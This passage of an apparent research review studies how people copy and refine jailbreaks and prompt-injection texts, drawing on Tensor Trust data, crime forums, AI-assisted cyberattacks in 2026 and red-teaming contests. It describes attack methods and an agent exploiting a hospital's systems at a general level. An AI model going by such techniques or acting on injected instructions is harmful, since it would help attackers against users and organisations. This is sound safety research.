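Players reused 10.0% of the texts that had beaten them and 0.03% of the matched texts they had never received. The gap was still 8.8 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between texts and for each text's popularity. The 0.03% is roughly how often a player came up with a circulating text independently or picked it up outside the game, so people seldom hit on the same wording by chance.

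Targets used the same attacker's other texts no more often than the matched texts. This is evidence against the explanation that attackers and targets were chatting outside the game, because the targets should then have picked up those other texts too.

Players were somewhat selective, but they often copied texts without proof that the texts worked. They reused only 1.0% of near-misses, in which the model's reply began with the right words but went on too long to count, and 0.7% of texts that had plainly failed. Failures were so common, however, that at those rates players reused about 1,550 texts that had failed against them, compared with 1,380 that had succeeded. A player may have known from elsewhere that a failed text was good, or may just have liked the look of it.

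### Who copied, and how much it mattered

In this game, 81% of the reuse that occurred within two weeks of a successful attack occurred within the first day. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe repairs its safeguards every 24 hours, by which time most of this copying would already have begun.

Players who were already attacking often also did most of this reuse. Those who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a text that had beaten them than one that had failed. Among players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Being beaten changed which text people used, but did not noticeably change whether they attacked at all in the following week.

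The game bears on whether a public jailbreak would tempt new people into misuse, a possibility that Clymer and colleagues leave out of their simulation. Only six players made their first attack by reusing one they had received. However, only 77 players had received any attack before making their first, so few had the chance. Everyone had also joined a game about attacking other people, so there was little room for a received attack to tempt them into it.

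Chen and colleagues then worked backwards from the attacks to see where the attacker's text had come from:

| Attacker's history with the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Had received a close variant | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Was the first known user | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it before, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

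In 23.2% of successful hijacks (attacks that made the model open the account directly), the attacker used a text they had received before first using it. If those players had instead written their own texts and done as well as first users usually did, they would still have succeeded 4.1% of the time, so the total number of successes would have fallen by about 17% rather than 23.2%. The fall would have been smaller if the copiers were better attackers than average, and larger if they would also have lost the ideas behind their variants.

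The 17 percent gain is small compared with the hundredfold increase in holders in the earlier example of a pooled search, mostly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Tensor Trust players could often break in with a text they wrote themselves, so copying one saved them effort. In the earlier example, almost nobody could find the technique alone. Copying matters most for techniques that few people could find, and the game provides little evidence about those.

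### What happened when players repaired their defences

Players who lost money in a breach returned within a week only 27% of the time. Those who returned changed their defences 78% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes helped by comparing how often later attacks with the same or nearly the same text succeeded against the repaired account and against other players' accounts over the same period. In the 203 breaches with enough attacks to compare, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more for the player who had made the change than for other players (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). The size of the effect is uncertain because players chose when to make changes and a few heavily used attacks strongly influence the estimate, but there is little doubt that the changes helped.

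Repairs stop the exact text that prompted them more reliably than they stop later versions of it. The relative fall was 47.4 points when the researchers counted only the text that had caused the breach, and 16.5 points when they used a looser definition of a variant. Each figure rests on a somewhat different set of breaches, but both are consistent with what Shen and colleagues saw when they reworded old jailbreaks.

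Each of these repairs protected only one account. The same kinds of attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time against other accounts, so an attack that had stopped working on one account was still worth copying. When a company repairs its chatbot, the repair reaches all users at once, which should make copied jailbreaks lose their value much sooner. But the company has to keep the model useful to millions of people, so it can't be as strict as a Tensor Trust player, who can forbid nearly everything.

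### From a permitted game to misuse

Attacking was allowed in Tensor Trust and earned players only virtual money. Nobody risked a ban or arrest, and no real person was harmed. People considering a crime have more reasons to hesitate, so they may copy less. Revenge was also a motive in the game. In a third of cases of reuse, the player used the text against the person who had sent it. Someone who copies a jailbreak for a chatbot has no such motive.

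Other differences suggest the opposite. Players received these texts whether or not they wanted them, and many never opened the record. Forum readers were usually looking for a technique, so a larger share of them might use what they find.

The tasks also differ in what happens after the model complies. Once the model had replied with the right words, the money moved and the attack was over, but someone who gets past a chatbot's refusals still has to use the answer. The 10.0% therefore can't be read as the share of forum readers who would use a posted jailbreak, still less as the share who would do damage with it.

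The more general findings are more likely to apply to misuse. People who are already active will probably be quick to copy a text that visibly works, because copying it takes almost no effort. The same should be true of misuse whenever a text is equally easy to try, which suggests that a shared jailbreak would mainly help people who were already making attempts.

### Whether people improve on what they copy

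There is much less evidence that players improved the texts. Tensor Trust players who had lost to a text were 2.5 percentage points more likely to later use a variant that nobody had tried before, so some of them did experiment. But variants of received texts succeeded 8.7% of the time, about half as often as exact copies. This may be because some players adapted texts that had never worked or tried harder targets. Variants produced 14.8% of the successes but 25.8% of the money taken, so they beat richer accounts on average. Nobody ran a variant and its original against the same defences, which would show whether players were making the texts better.

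Shen and colleagues describe something closer to sustained development. One account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Shen and colleagues did not test whether each version worked better than the one before. Since developers were changing the models at the same time, much of this effort may have gone into keeping the jailbreaks working rather than raising their success rates.

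*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews, held in the weeks after ChatGPT came out, with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. Participants described taking ideas from one another's prompts, sometimes tweaking them, and posting the results. One compared this to improvised theatre, in which people "mess around with the same idea over and over", which could mean that the prompts were improving or only being repeated.

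Some habits made it hard for knowledge to build up. Most participants kept no orderly record of what they had tried, and much of what the wider group knew was in screenshots scattered across social media. Outside professional teams, people typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attempt. Inie and colleagues also found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than broader strategies. When a technique fails, a person who copied a text without learning the strategy behind it has to wait for somebody else to come up with a new one.

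The interviews took place when chatbots were new to the public and had weak safeguards. The researchers recruited the people who posted most and asked them to suggest others. All participants said they meant no harm. Such a sample would miss people who keep their methods to themselves.

If users were building on one another's work, their jailbreak attempts might become more elaborate over time. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for this in 2.2 million conversations with chatbots. They scored a sample of about 104,000 on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Jailbreak attempts were hardly any more complex than ordinary conversations. Of 36 comparisons, only three showed even a small difference. The largest was in length, where one kind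 of message was longer than the other about 60% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. Users' messages also stayed about as complex over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic after an update in June 2023.

The evidence is too weak to support Creo and colleagues' conclusion that users are "stuck" at a certain level and that the supposed arms race between users and developers has limits. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the replies as toxic too. This method would miss a polite request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and would count it as a successful jailbreak if a user and a chatbot swore at each other. The trend over time also comes from a single dataset.

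Shen and colleagues, who relied on users' own labels, got a different result on length. Shared jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts and grew longer over the year, but longer ones did not work significantly better. Length and vocabulary are poor measures of skill because a short text can be the product of months of other people's trial and error.

All of these studies are about getting a model to do what its developer or its instructions forbid. None measured whether people who share advice start getting more accurate or useful answers. There is no comparable evidence on how people copy or improve techniques for that purpose.

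### How much depends on a few people

Most people who share a jailbreak do it once. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had posted one, and 632 of them never posted another. Only 28 accounts (3.5%) kept producing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared an average of nine each, which was at most about 18% of all the jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks therefore came from people who posted only once or a few times.

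Readers far outnumber both groups. On one forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT, 183 accounts had shared a jailbreak in the form the researchers collected, out of about 13,500 members. The rest may have been copying, commenting or just looking. Forum data can't show how many copied a jailbreak, because copying leaves no trace.

A trial would probably miss the persistent contributors. A random sample of 50 from the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts of any kind would have had a 17.5% chance of including at least one of the 28. Recruiting from the general public would make the chance much smaller. Missing them might not matter, since persistent contributors are not necessarily more skilled, and nobody has compared the success rates of jailbreaks by regular and occasional contributors.

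Know-how about crime in general seems to be more concentrated. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) analysed about 373,000 posts and comments on fraud from a dark-web forum, written between 2018 and January 2026. They divided fraud into six stages, from getting tools to laundering the money. The 8.8% of users who were active in at least three stages wrote 48.4% of the material. Half of the other users were active for less than a day. Only 0.30% of the posts and comments mentioned AI, so these figures may not apply to prompting.

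What spreads also depends on who shares it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) compares two communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In one, people who made images and people who taught others did most of the sharing, and they discussed downloadable models and jailbroken general-purpose ones. In the other, promoters of commercial tools did most of it. The researchers looked only at commercial tools in the second community, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, someone who has been taught a technique may be able to adapt when a model changes, while a customer depends on the seller to do so.

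### Keeping a technique back

Some people who discover jailbreaks try to keep them from spreading. Shen and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from a chat server to prompt websites and 142 days to reach public forums, far longer than the usual time of about 23 days. They found the reason in the server's comments, where members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

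Whether such secrecy makes misuse worse depends on how long the misuse takes. Suppose a public post gives 1,000 people a jailbreak that the developer fixes after seven days, while a private group of 20 keeps one working for 100 days. The post provides 7,000 person-days of access and the group has 2,000, but only the group's members could complete a project that needs 20 days of access. The public post would do more damage through brief misuse, such as getting a single abusive text. For a long project, the private group is the greater worry, and researchers who collect public posts will not see it.

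Well-meaning people who discover a technique have to decide how much to publish. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly shared openly, and some kept public collections that were useful to developers trying to close gaps. One participant remembered a single complaint, from someone who thought publicising jailbreaks would make them a craze. Professional testers from different employers also had an invitation-only chat group, so some knowledge circulated privately among people who wanted to fix models.

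Creo and colleagues worry most about academics who publish complex attacks. They argue that ordinary users don't come up with such attacks, so publishing one could give users a method they would never have devised and developers are not ready for. Their data on complexity gives this argument little support, but the danger is still real wherever a published method is easy to copy, however complex it is.

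As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest telling a system's owner which technique beat it but withholding the full text of the attack, perhaps until the owner has fixed the weakness. Exact copying was common enough in Tensor Trust that this might prevent a good deal of reuse. They present it as an idea to test, because a description can also teach the technique, and an owner who can't see the whole attack may take longer to fix the weakness.

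## What shared techniques do for people who intend harm

Copying a jailbreak takes seconds, and most people who do it probably never hurt anyone. How much sharing adds to misuse depends on the people who do intend harm, and on whether the techniques they copy help them cause it. Crime forums are a good place to look for evidence, because members discuss fairly openly what works for them and what doesn't.

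### Reading the crime forums

The largest study of this kind, by Hughes and colleagues, was led from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps a database of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels going back over 15 years. The researchers searched it for threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, since words like "model" have other common uses.

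They then read 3,203 of the threads closely. Random samples supplied 600, half of them spread across topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about writing software with AI, but roughly a fifth were irrelevant. The model also labeled threads as cases where somebody had used AI to overcome a barrier, but nearly all of these labels were wrong, so they can't be used to count successes.

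The researchers found that the discussions the model picked gave a "wholly misleading" picture of the forums. They had asked it for discussions of coding, and it missed other uses of AI that were far more common in the random samples. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

### What members got out of AI

Although jailbreaks were widely shared, Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that a jailbroken chatbot had helped a beginner write working criminal software. People who tried these chatbots reported that the chatbots produced usable code only with a lot of expert guidance. The researchers also found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. When one community member posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another joked that such malware would give a threat analyst very little work.

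Most of the members who did benefit could already program. They split a job into ordinary steps and asked for help with each, often for a day job or a hobby. These requests gave a chatbot no reason to refuse, so a jailbreak would have added nothing. A criminal business can also get much of the software it needs, such as a website or a script for sorting emails, by asking for it directly, without triggering safeguards against harmful requests.

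No community had formed around prompting models to write malware, perhaps partly because prompting advice goes out of date quickly, though people who make AI images have formed communities despite this. Members shared more practical methods for businesses that make small amounts of money many times over. They used models to fill websites with articles for advertising revenue, run social media bots, and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even these methods took a lot of work. One member guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy a popular scheme involving an AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail, because the people behind the original had money for advertising and a large supply of fake followers.

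Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026. From January onwards, they saw members widely adopt Anthropic's Claude for general programming, while instruction files for agents came into demand. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. People who had finished a project complained that the code was hard to maintain, or that nobody would pay for the result.

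The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The extended collection held 175,290 threads, about 77,000 more than seven months before. Unless the database also gained older threads, the number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. The researchers read 575 of them closely, and the language model had picked all but 27. They say such a sample overstates how much members talk about coding and can miss other uses.

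### How much silence proves

Most of the study's reassuring findings are about things the researchers looked for and did not find. They argue that if people were getting real results from AI, others on the forums would know. A member with a repeatable method could sell it or show it off for status, and a market in tools and tutorials would soon follow.

This is a good argument about people who make a living selling to other forum members. It is weaker for someone whose method would stop working if others learned of it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful users may prefer to keep quiet. They also studied only public forums.

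They interpret silence differently elsewhere in the study. Discussion of automated article-writing peaked early and then declined steadily, which they take as a sign that the methods had begun to work and members had less to ask. If people go quiet once a method works, a lack of talk about malware can't by itself show that the methods failed. The cases differ because the article-writers talked a great deal before they went quiet, while a similar burst of practical advice about malware never appeared. But a small group could have solved its problems in private without producing such a burst.

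The sample could also have missed rare successes. Even if no thread in a random sample of 600 describes a certain kind of success, as many as one in 200 of all 97,895 threads, or nearly 500, could still do so. The further 20,000 discussions make a number that large unlikely, but a few dozen could easily have escaped notice. A few dozen successes would hardly change the economics of cybercrime, though they could still hurt a lot of people.

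Hughes and colleagues also find it reassuring that AI does not seem to have made criminals much richer. Members complained of falling prices and crowded markets, and some took low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Criminals' earnings are a poor guide to harm, because competing criminals can all earn less while the public loses more. If AI lets every scammer contact ten times as many people, and growing suspicion cuts the share who pay by four-fifths, each scammer still has twice as many victims as before. The scammers may be no better off, though, if they make less from each victim because they are spending more on advertising and fake accounts.

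### Whether jailbroken answers are good enough to use

Jailbroken chatbots may have disappointed forum members partly because jailbreaks make answers worse. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier tests had exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. They also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to reduce its abilities.

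This loss is hard to measure on harmful questions because someone would need to know the right answers and check them. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) got around this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with their original accuracy. Every jailbreak they tried got the models to answer mathematics questions again, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 92%. The loss varied greatly between jailbreaks, even between some that prevented refusals about equally well.

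Even a moderate loss of accuracy matters when a project depends on many answers. If someone needs ten correct answers in a row, can't tell when one is wrong, and uses a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are correct is 35%. If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy to 70%, the chance falls to 3%. The drop is much smaller for an expert who catches most of the mistakes. This fits what forum members said about needing expertise, although they were mostly talking about code and none of them measured anything.

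Trials that give participants a model with its safeguards switched off may overstate the help that a real jailbreak provides, because those participants get the model's full accuracy and someone using a jailbreak may get less. But the two jailbreak studies tested models that are now old, and a community could learn which jailbreaks reduce accuracy least if some members can judge the answers. Downloadable models also needn't lose accuracy, since OpenAI's researchers removed refusals from gpt-oss without reducing its general ability.

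### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. Security professionals originally built this software to test their clients' defences.

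Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that AI software works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, adjusts at once after a failure, and costs little to run. The agency said that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so defenders who were watching could detect them easily.

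The report doesn't contradict the forum study, which stopped two months before the rise began, but it is harder to reconcile with other statements from the autumn. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September.

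Delay may be part of the explanation, since victims can take weeks to discover and report a break-in. The statements may also be about different things. AI was helping software makers find previously unknown flaws, while the attackers in the agency's report were using flaws that organisations should have fixed long before. Attacks that use known flaws can increase without any increase in attacks that use previously unknown ones.

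Security companies also reported that breaches had increased, by 30% to 100% in a Reuters survey of 16 firms (Kobie, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, 2026). For example, Guy Segal of the Israeli company Sygnia realised that his firm had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

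Hughes and colleagues warn that security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. This is fair, although a firm that turns away paying customers probably does have more work than it can handle. The survey can't show how much of that work is due to AI.

More attempts can cause more harm even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal working by hand attacks ten organisations a month and gets into one in 50, or about one every five months. With automated software, the same criminal attacks 500 a month and gets into one in 100. The success rate has halved, but there are now five break-ins a month, 25 times as many as before. An uplift trial that gives each participant one practice attack and records who completes it would show only that the software lowered the success rate. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review,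 the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing what they want.

### Know-how, access or better models

The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets a program use a model directly, and these resellers sell access without the developer's permission.) So shared tools, resold access and better models could all have contributed.

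Models have improved. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute. But attackers have been getting results from much weaker models. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was following dozens of groups that had let AI agents make decisions. Many used older open-weight models whose safeguards are "easy to overcome", and an attacker who met a refusal could often try again. The latest advances can't explain those attacks, although the older models may still have been better than whatever the groups used a year earlier.

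Resold access is a weaker explanation for the timing. Hughes and colleagues saw people reselling OpenAI credit within months of ChatGPT's release, so the trade was already years old by September 2026. Resold access could explain a sudden rise only if it had recently become much cheaper or easier to get, and there is no public evidence on that.

The remaining possibility is that people were sharing know-how. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it what to look for or how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of flaw. The attacker needed no skill at prompting, because the people who wrote the attack software had already worked out how to guide a model through a break-in.

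This is a kind of sharing that resembles the pooled search described earlier, in which a few people do the hard work and many others use it. But the know-how came from security professionals, and it spread as a program instead of as advice or a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues had observed that the criminal underground rarely invents new technology and mostly adapts what legitimate industry produces. A trial that gives people only a chat window will miss this kind of help, however freely they can talk to one another. RAND's later test, in which agent software solved its practice attacks, came much closer to capturing it.

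It isn't clear how much the software helps beginners. Johnson writes that it makes ordinary models powerful "in the right hands", and nobody has said how skilled the attacker in Argentina was. According to The Record, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the growing danger to AI tools used "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". An experienced criminal may write a one-line instruction because it's quicker, and would still know what to do if the agent got stuck.

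A rise in misuse may not divide neatly among its causes. Suppose a group makes two break-ins a month with its old tools and an old model. New software alone would raise this to five, a better model alone to six, and both together to 20. Once the group has both, taking away the software would prevent 14 break-ins, and taking away the better model would prevent 15. These add up to 29, although the increase was 18, because most of the break-ins needed both and are counted twice.

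The public evidence best fits attackers combining freely available attack software with cheap models good enough to run it. There is little sign that jailbreaks or prompting tips from forums helped them much. Investigators could test this by recording, for each attack, which model the attackers used, how they got access to it, and whether they copied their instructions or wrote their own.

### Know-how for sale

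Some people buy access to supposedly unrestricted chatbots instead of learning jailbreaking techniques from a forum. Until late 2024, sellers advertised these chatbots on most of the major crime forums. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but very little discussion of anything useful that people had done with them. Interest fell from early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models themselves.

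Hughes and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues, who in 2023 examined 212 services selling access to jailbroken or unrestricted models. At least some of the services worked, since the researchers used them to produce basic malicious code and phishing messages. But the 212 services relied on only eight underlying systems, an average of more than 26 services per system, so one fix by a developer could disable dozens at once.

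### Sexual images of real people

Someone who wants a sexual image of a real person faces few of the obstacles that limited other misuse. The user can see at once whether the image looks convincing, so accuracy isn't a problem. Making it requires no further skill, equipment or planning, and it can harm the victim as soon as anyone else sees it.

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues point out that the image generator had very few restrictions and that any untrained user could produce such images in large numbers. When a model is this permissive, nobody needs a jailbreak, and users only have to tell one another that it works.

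Copying a technique matters much more when getting past a model's refusals is the whole task, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a shared technique raises the chance of getting past refusals from 10% to 90%. Someone who wants an abusive image has no further steps, so of 10,000 people who try, the number who succeed rises from 1,000 to 9,000. Someone who wants to make money from malware has four more steps, each with a 30% chance of success, so of 10,000 people who try, the number who succeed rises from about 8 to about 73. The technique multiplies successes by nine in both cases, but it adds 8,000 in the first and about 65 in the second.

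Even a short-lived jailbreak is enough for this kind of misuse, and a later repair would not remove the images already in circulation.

Safeguards seem to have prevented some of this abuse. In 2023, a forum member was selling fake nude images of any woman a customer chose, at $1 for one or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues take the existence of such services as evidence that most people could not easily get the images from mainstream models, and suggest tracking the price as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. The idea is worth trying, but a falling price could mean either that safeguards had weakened or that more sellers were competing. The 2023 prices were also low enough that safeguards cost buyers very little.

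Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. They think safeguards can keep harassment from spreading to large numbers of casual users, but can't stop specialists who are willing to make the effort. They cite a 2024 study of dark-web forums in which people who make images of child sexual abuse were retraining models to suit their purposes and get around restrictions. They were developing and sharing techniques together, which the researchers had looked for but not found among malware writers.

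## Using crowds to find what a model can be made to do

Forum posts and attack reports show what people did with a model after its release. To find out sooner what a large group could get from it, a developer can invite many people to try and offer prizes for getting the most out of the model or getting past its safeguards. A cheaper method is to test a small sample of queries and extrapolate the results to the number of queries that users will send.

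### Paying for the best performance

Palisade Research tried opening elicitation to outsiders in March 2025. The rise from 40% to 92% on hacking exercises, mentioned earlier, was Palisade's own work. Both figures are for GPT-4o, so the gain came from better ways of using the model. Petrov and Volkov also cite a benchmark on which Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% for two kinds of task. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the software around the model. Since one team can miss this much, having several teams compete might reveal more of what a model can do.

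Palisade added tracks for AI agents to two "capture the flag" contests run by the training company Hack The Box. Each puzzle in such a contest hides a string of text, and a team proves that it has solved the puzzle by submitting the string. The first contest had 20 puzzles, 403 registered teams and a prize pool of $7,500. Petrov and Volkov chose puzzles of which they expected AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14. The best agent came 20th. (Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19.)

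Petrov and Volkov had clearly underestimated what AI could do, but they could have found this out without a crowd. Their own entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt about solving this kind of puzzle, was one of the agents that solved 19 puzzles. Another entrant had spent 17 hours adapting existing agents, and a third had spent about 500 hours building new software. All three got the same score, so the contest results can't show whether the extra hours helped.

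The other contest, held a week later, is better evidence for asking outsiders to test what a model can do. It had 62 puzzles and more than 8,000 human teams. The best agent, from an outside team, solved 20 puzzles and finished ahead of about 90% of the human teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. If Palisade had tested alone, it would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 32%. About two-thirds of the puzzles required an agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. A forum member with the same problem could have fixed it by downloading somebody else's software.

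However, the "crowd" in that contest was a single outside team. Palisade had trouble recruiting for both events. It invited nine startups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted and most didn't reply. One of three invited researchers and one of two invited AI companies took part, and a few others volunteered. So the experiment is better evidence of what one outside team can add than of the most that thousands of people could achieve.

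Petrov and Volkov present $7,500 as a low price for the information and propose regular "elicitation bounties". The price was low partly because entrants had other reasons to do the work. At $50 an hour, the 500 hours that one team spent on its software would have cost $25,000, over three times the prize pool. A bounty for a task that nobody is already working on would probably have to pay more. Entries would also be harder to judge in biology, where there is no hidden string to check an answer against.

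### What hacking contests have shown since

These results are for models from early 2025, which did poorly on the hardest puzzles. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude solved nothing in two expert contests that April. In an easier contest, it progressed most slowly while a researcher passed it puzzles through a chat window, and much faster once it had a standard set of hacking tools.

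AI teams caught up with most human teams within a year. In a live contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, 2026), agents that chose their own prompts and tools came second overall. sylvie, who helped organise a 2026 contest, wrote that many players thought it had become impossible to place well without AI. The best people could still beat AI, at least in one large event that year, although Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers used agents.

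If agents can write their own prompts, people have less prompting advice to give one another, but they can still share the agents. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compared results across several benchmarks. In every one, adding agent software to a model raised its score more than moving to the next generation of model did. The review, from July, lists kinds of puzzle that agents still struggled with, including new mathematical cryptography and flaws that depend on precise timing. It also cites the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete doubles every few months, so a contest result can be out of date before the organisers publish it.

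### Contests to get past safeguards

Other contests reward people for making a model do something its developer has forbidden. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two of these, both testing filters meant to stop a model from helping with weapons. In one, a two-month bounty, entrants could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The prototype filters in that test also refused too many harmless requests.

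Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered clearly universal. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day and paid out $55,000.

The company Gray Swan runs larger contests, with support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one in which entrants tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, for example by revealing a patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers another, in which entrants hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email, to make it do something harmful without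 telling its user. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges of increasing difficulty.

| Contest | Entrants | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bounty | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demo | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Four passed every question, one with a clearly universal jailbreak |
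| Gray Swan, rule-breaking by agents | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes, against all 22 models |
| Gray Swan, hidden instructions | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes, against all 13 models |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | 217 active | Ten days | About 98% solved the first task and 34% the last |

Gray Swan counted a single forbidden action as a success in its contests, while Anthropic required detailed answers to every question, so Gray Swan's large numbers of successes don't mean that its entrants were more skilled. Entrants in the hidden-instructions contest also saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider their success rates, 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, higher than a real attacker could expect from a single attempt.

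Thousands of hours of testing can still leave the rate of rare jailbreaks very uncertain. Anthropic's demo produced one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If each hour had the same chance of producing one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 700 hours and one in 150,000. At a rate of one in 3,700 hours, 10,000 forum members who each spent an hour on the problem would together have a 93% chance of finding at least one.

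A test that finds no jailbreak can also be weak evidence that filters have improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a later version of Anthropic's filters. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But if the new filters were as hard to beat as those in the demo, there would still be a 63% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. The new filters may well be stronger, but this result alone doesn't show that. The calculation also treats all hours as equal, although an expert's hour is more productive than a beginner's.

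### Why a contest is not a community

In a contest, many people attack the same model, but the rules usually stop them from helping one another. Gray Swan's general rules forbid entrants to discuss or share jailbreaks until all the prizes are awarded, unless a particular contest allows it. In one of its contests, entrants had to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the event.

OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks are more closed. The company invited applications for a round on GPT-5 (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025) and for another in April 2026. The terms in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* limit entry to people the company has vetted and put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps dangerous material from spreading, but entrants can't learn from one another's work, even after the round ends.

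Prizes would discourage sharing even without such rules. Suppose an entrant with a promising idea has a 10% chance of winning $20,000 alone, worth $2,000 on average. Working with a partner raises the chance to 30%, worth $3,000 to each of them. If the entrant posts the idea publicly, somebody will almost certainly win, but the entrant's own chance drops to 1%, worth $200. Such entrants would form small teams, like the pair who found the clearly universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demo, and tell nobody else. Forum members who want admiration have the opposite incentive, since they have to share their ideas to get it.

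The records of the hidden-instructions contest suggest that this secrecy matters a lot. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, all produced by one person, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from a single person. Several people contributed to the last group, which worked in the fewest scenarios, three.

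For some models, successes began to rise faster around the time someone found a reusable template. In a community, hundreds of others could have used the same template that day. The count of 8,648 successes therefore reflects how often the finders reused their own ideas, with little or no copying by others.

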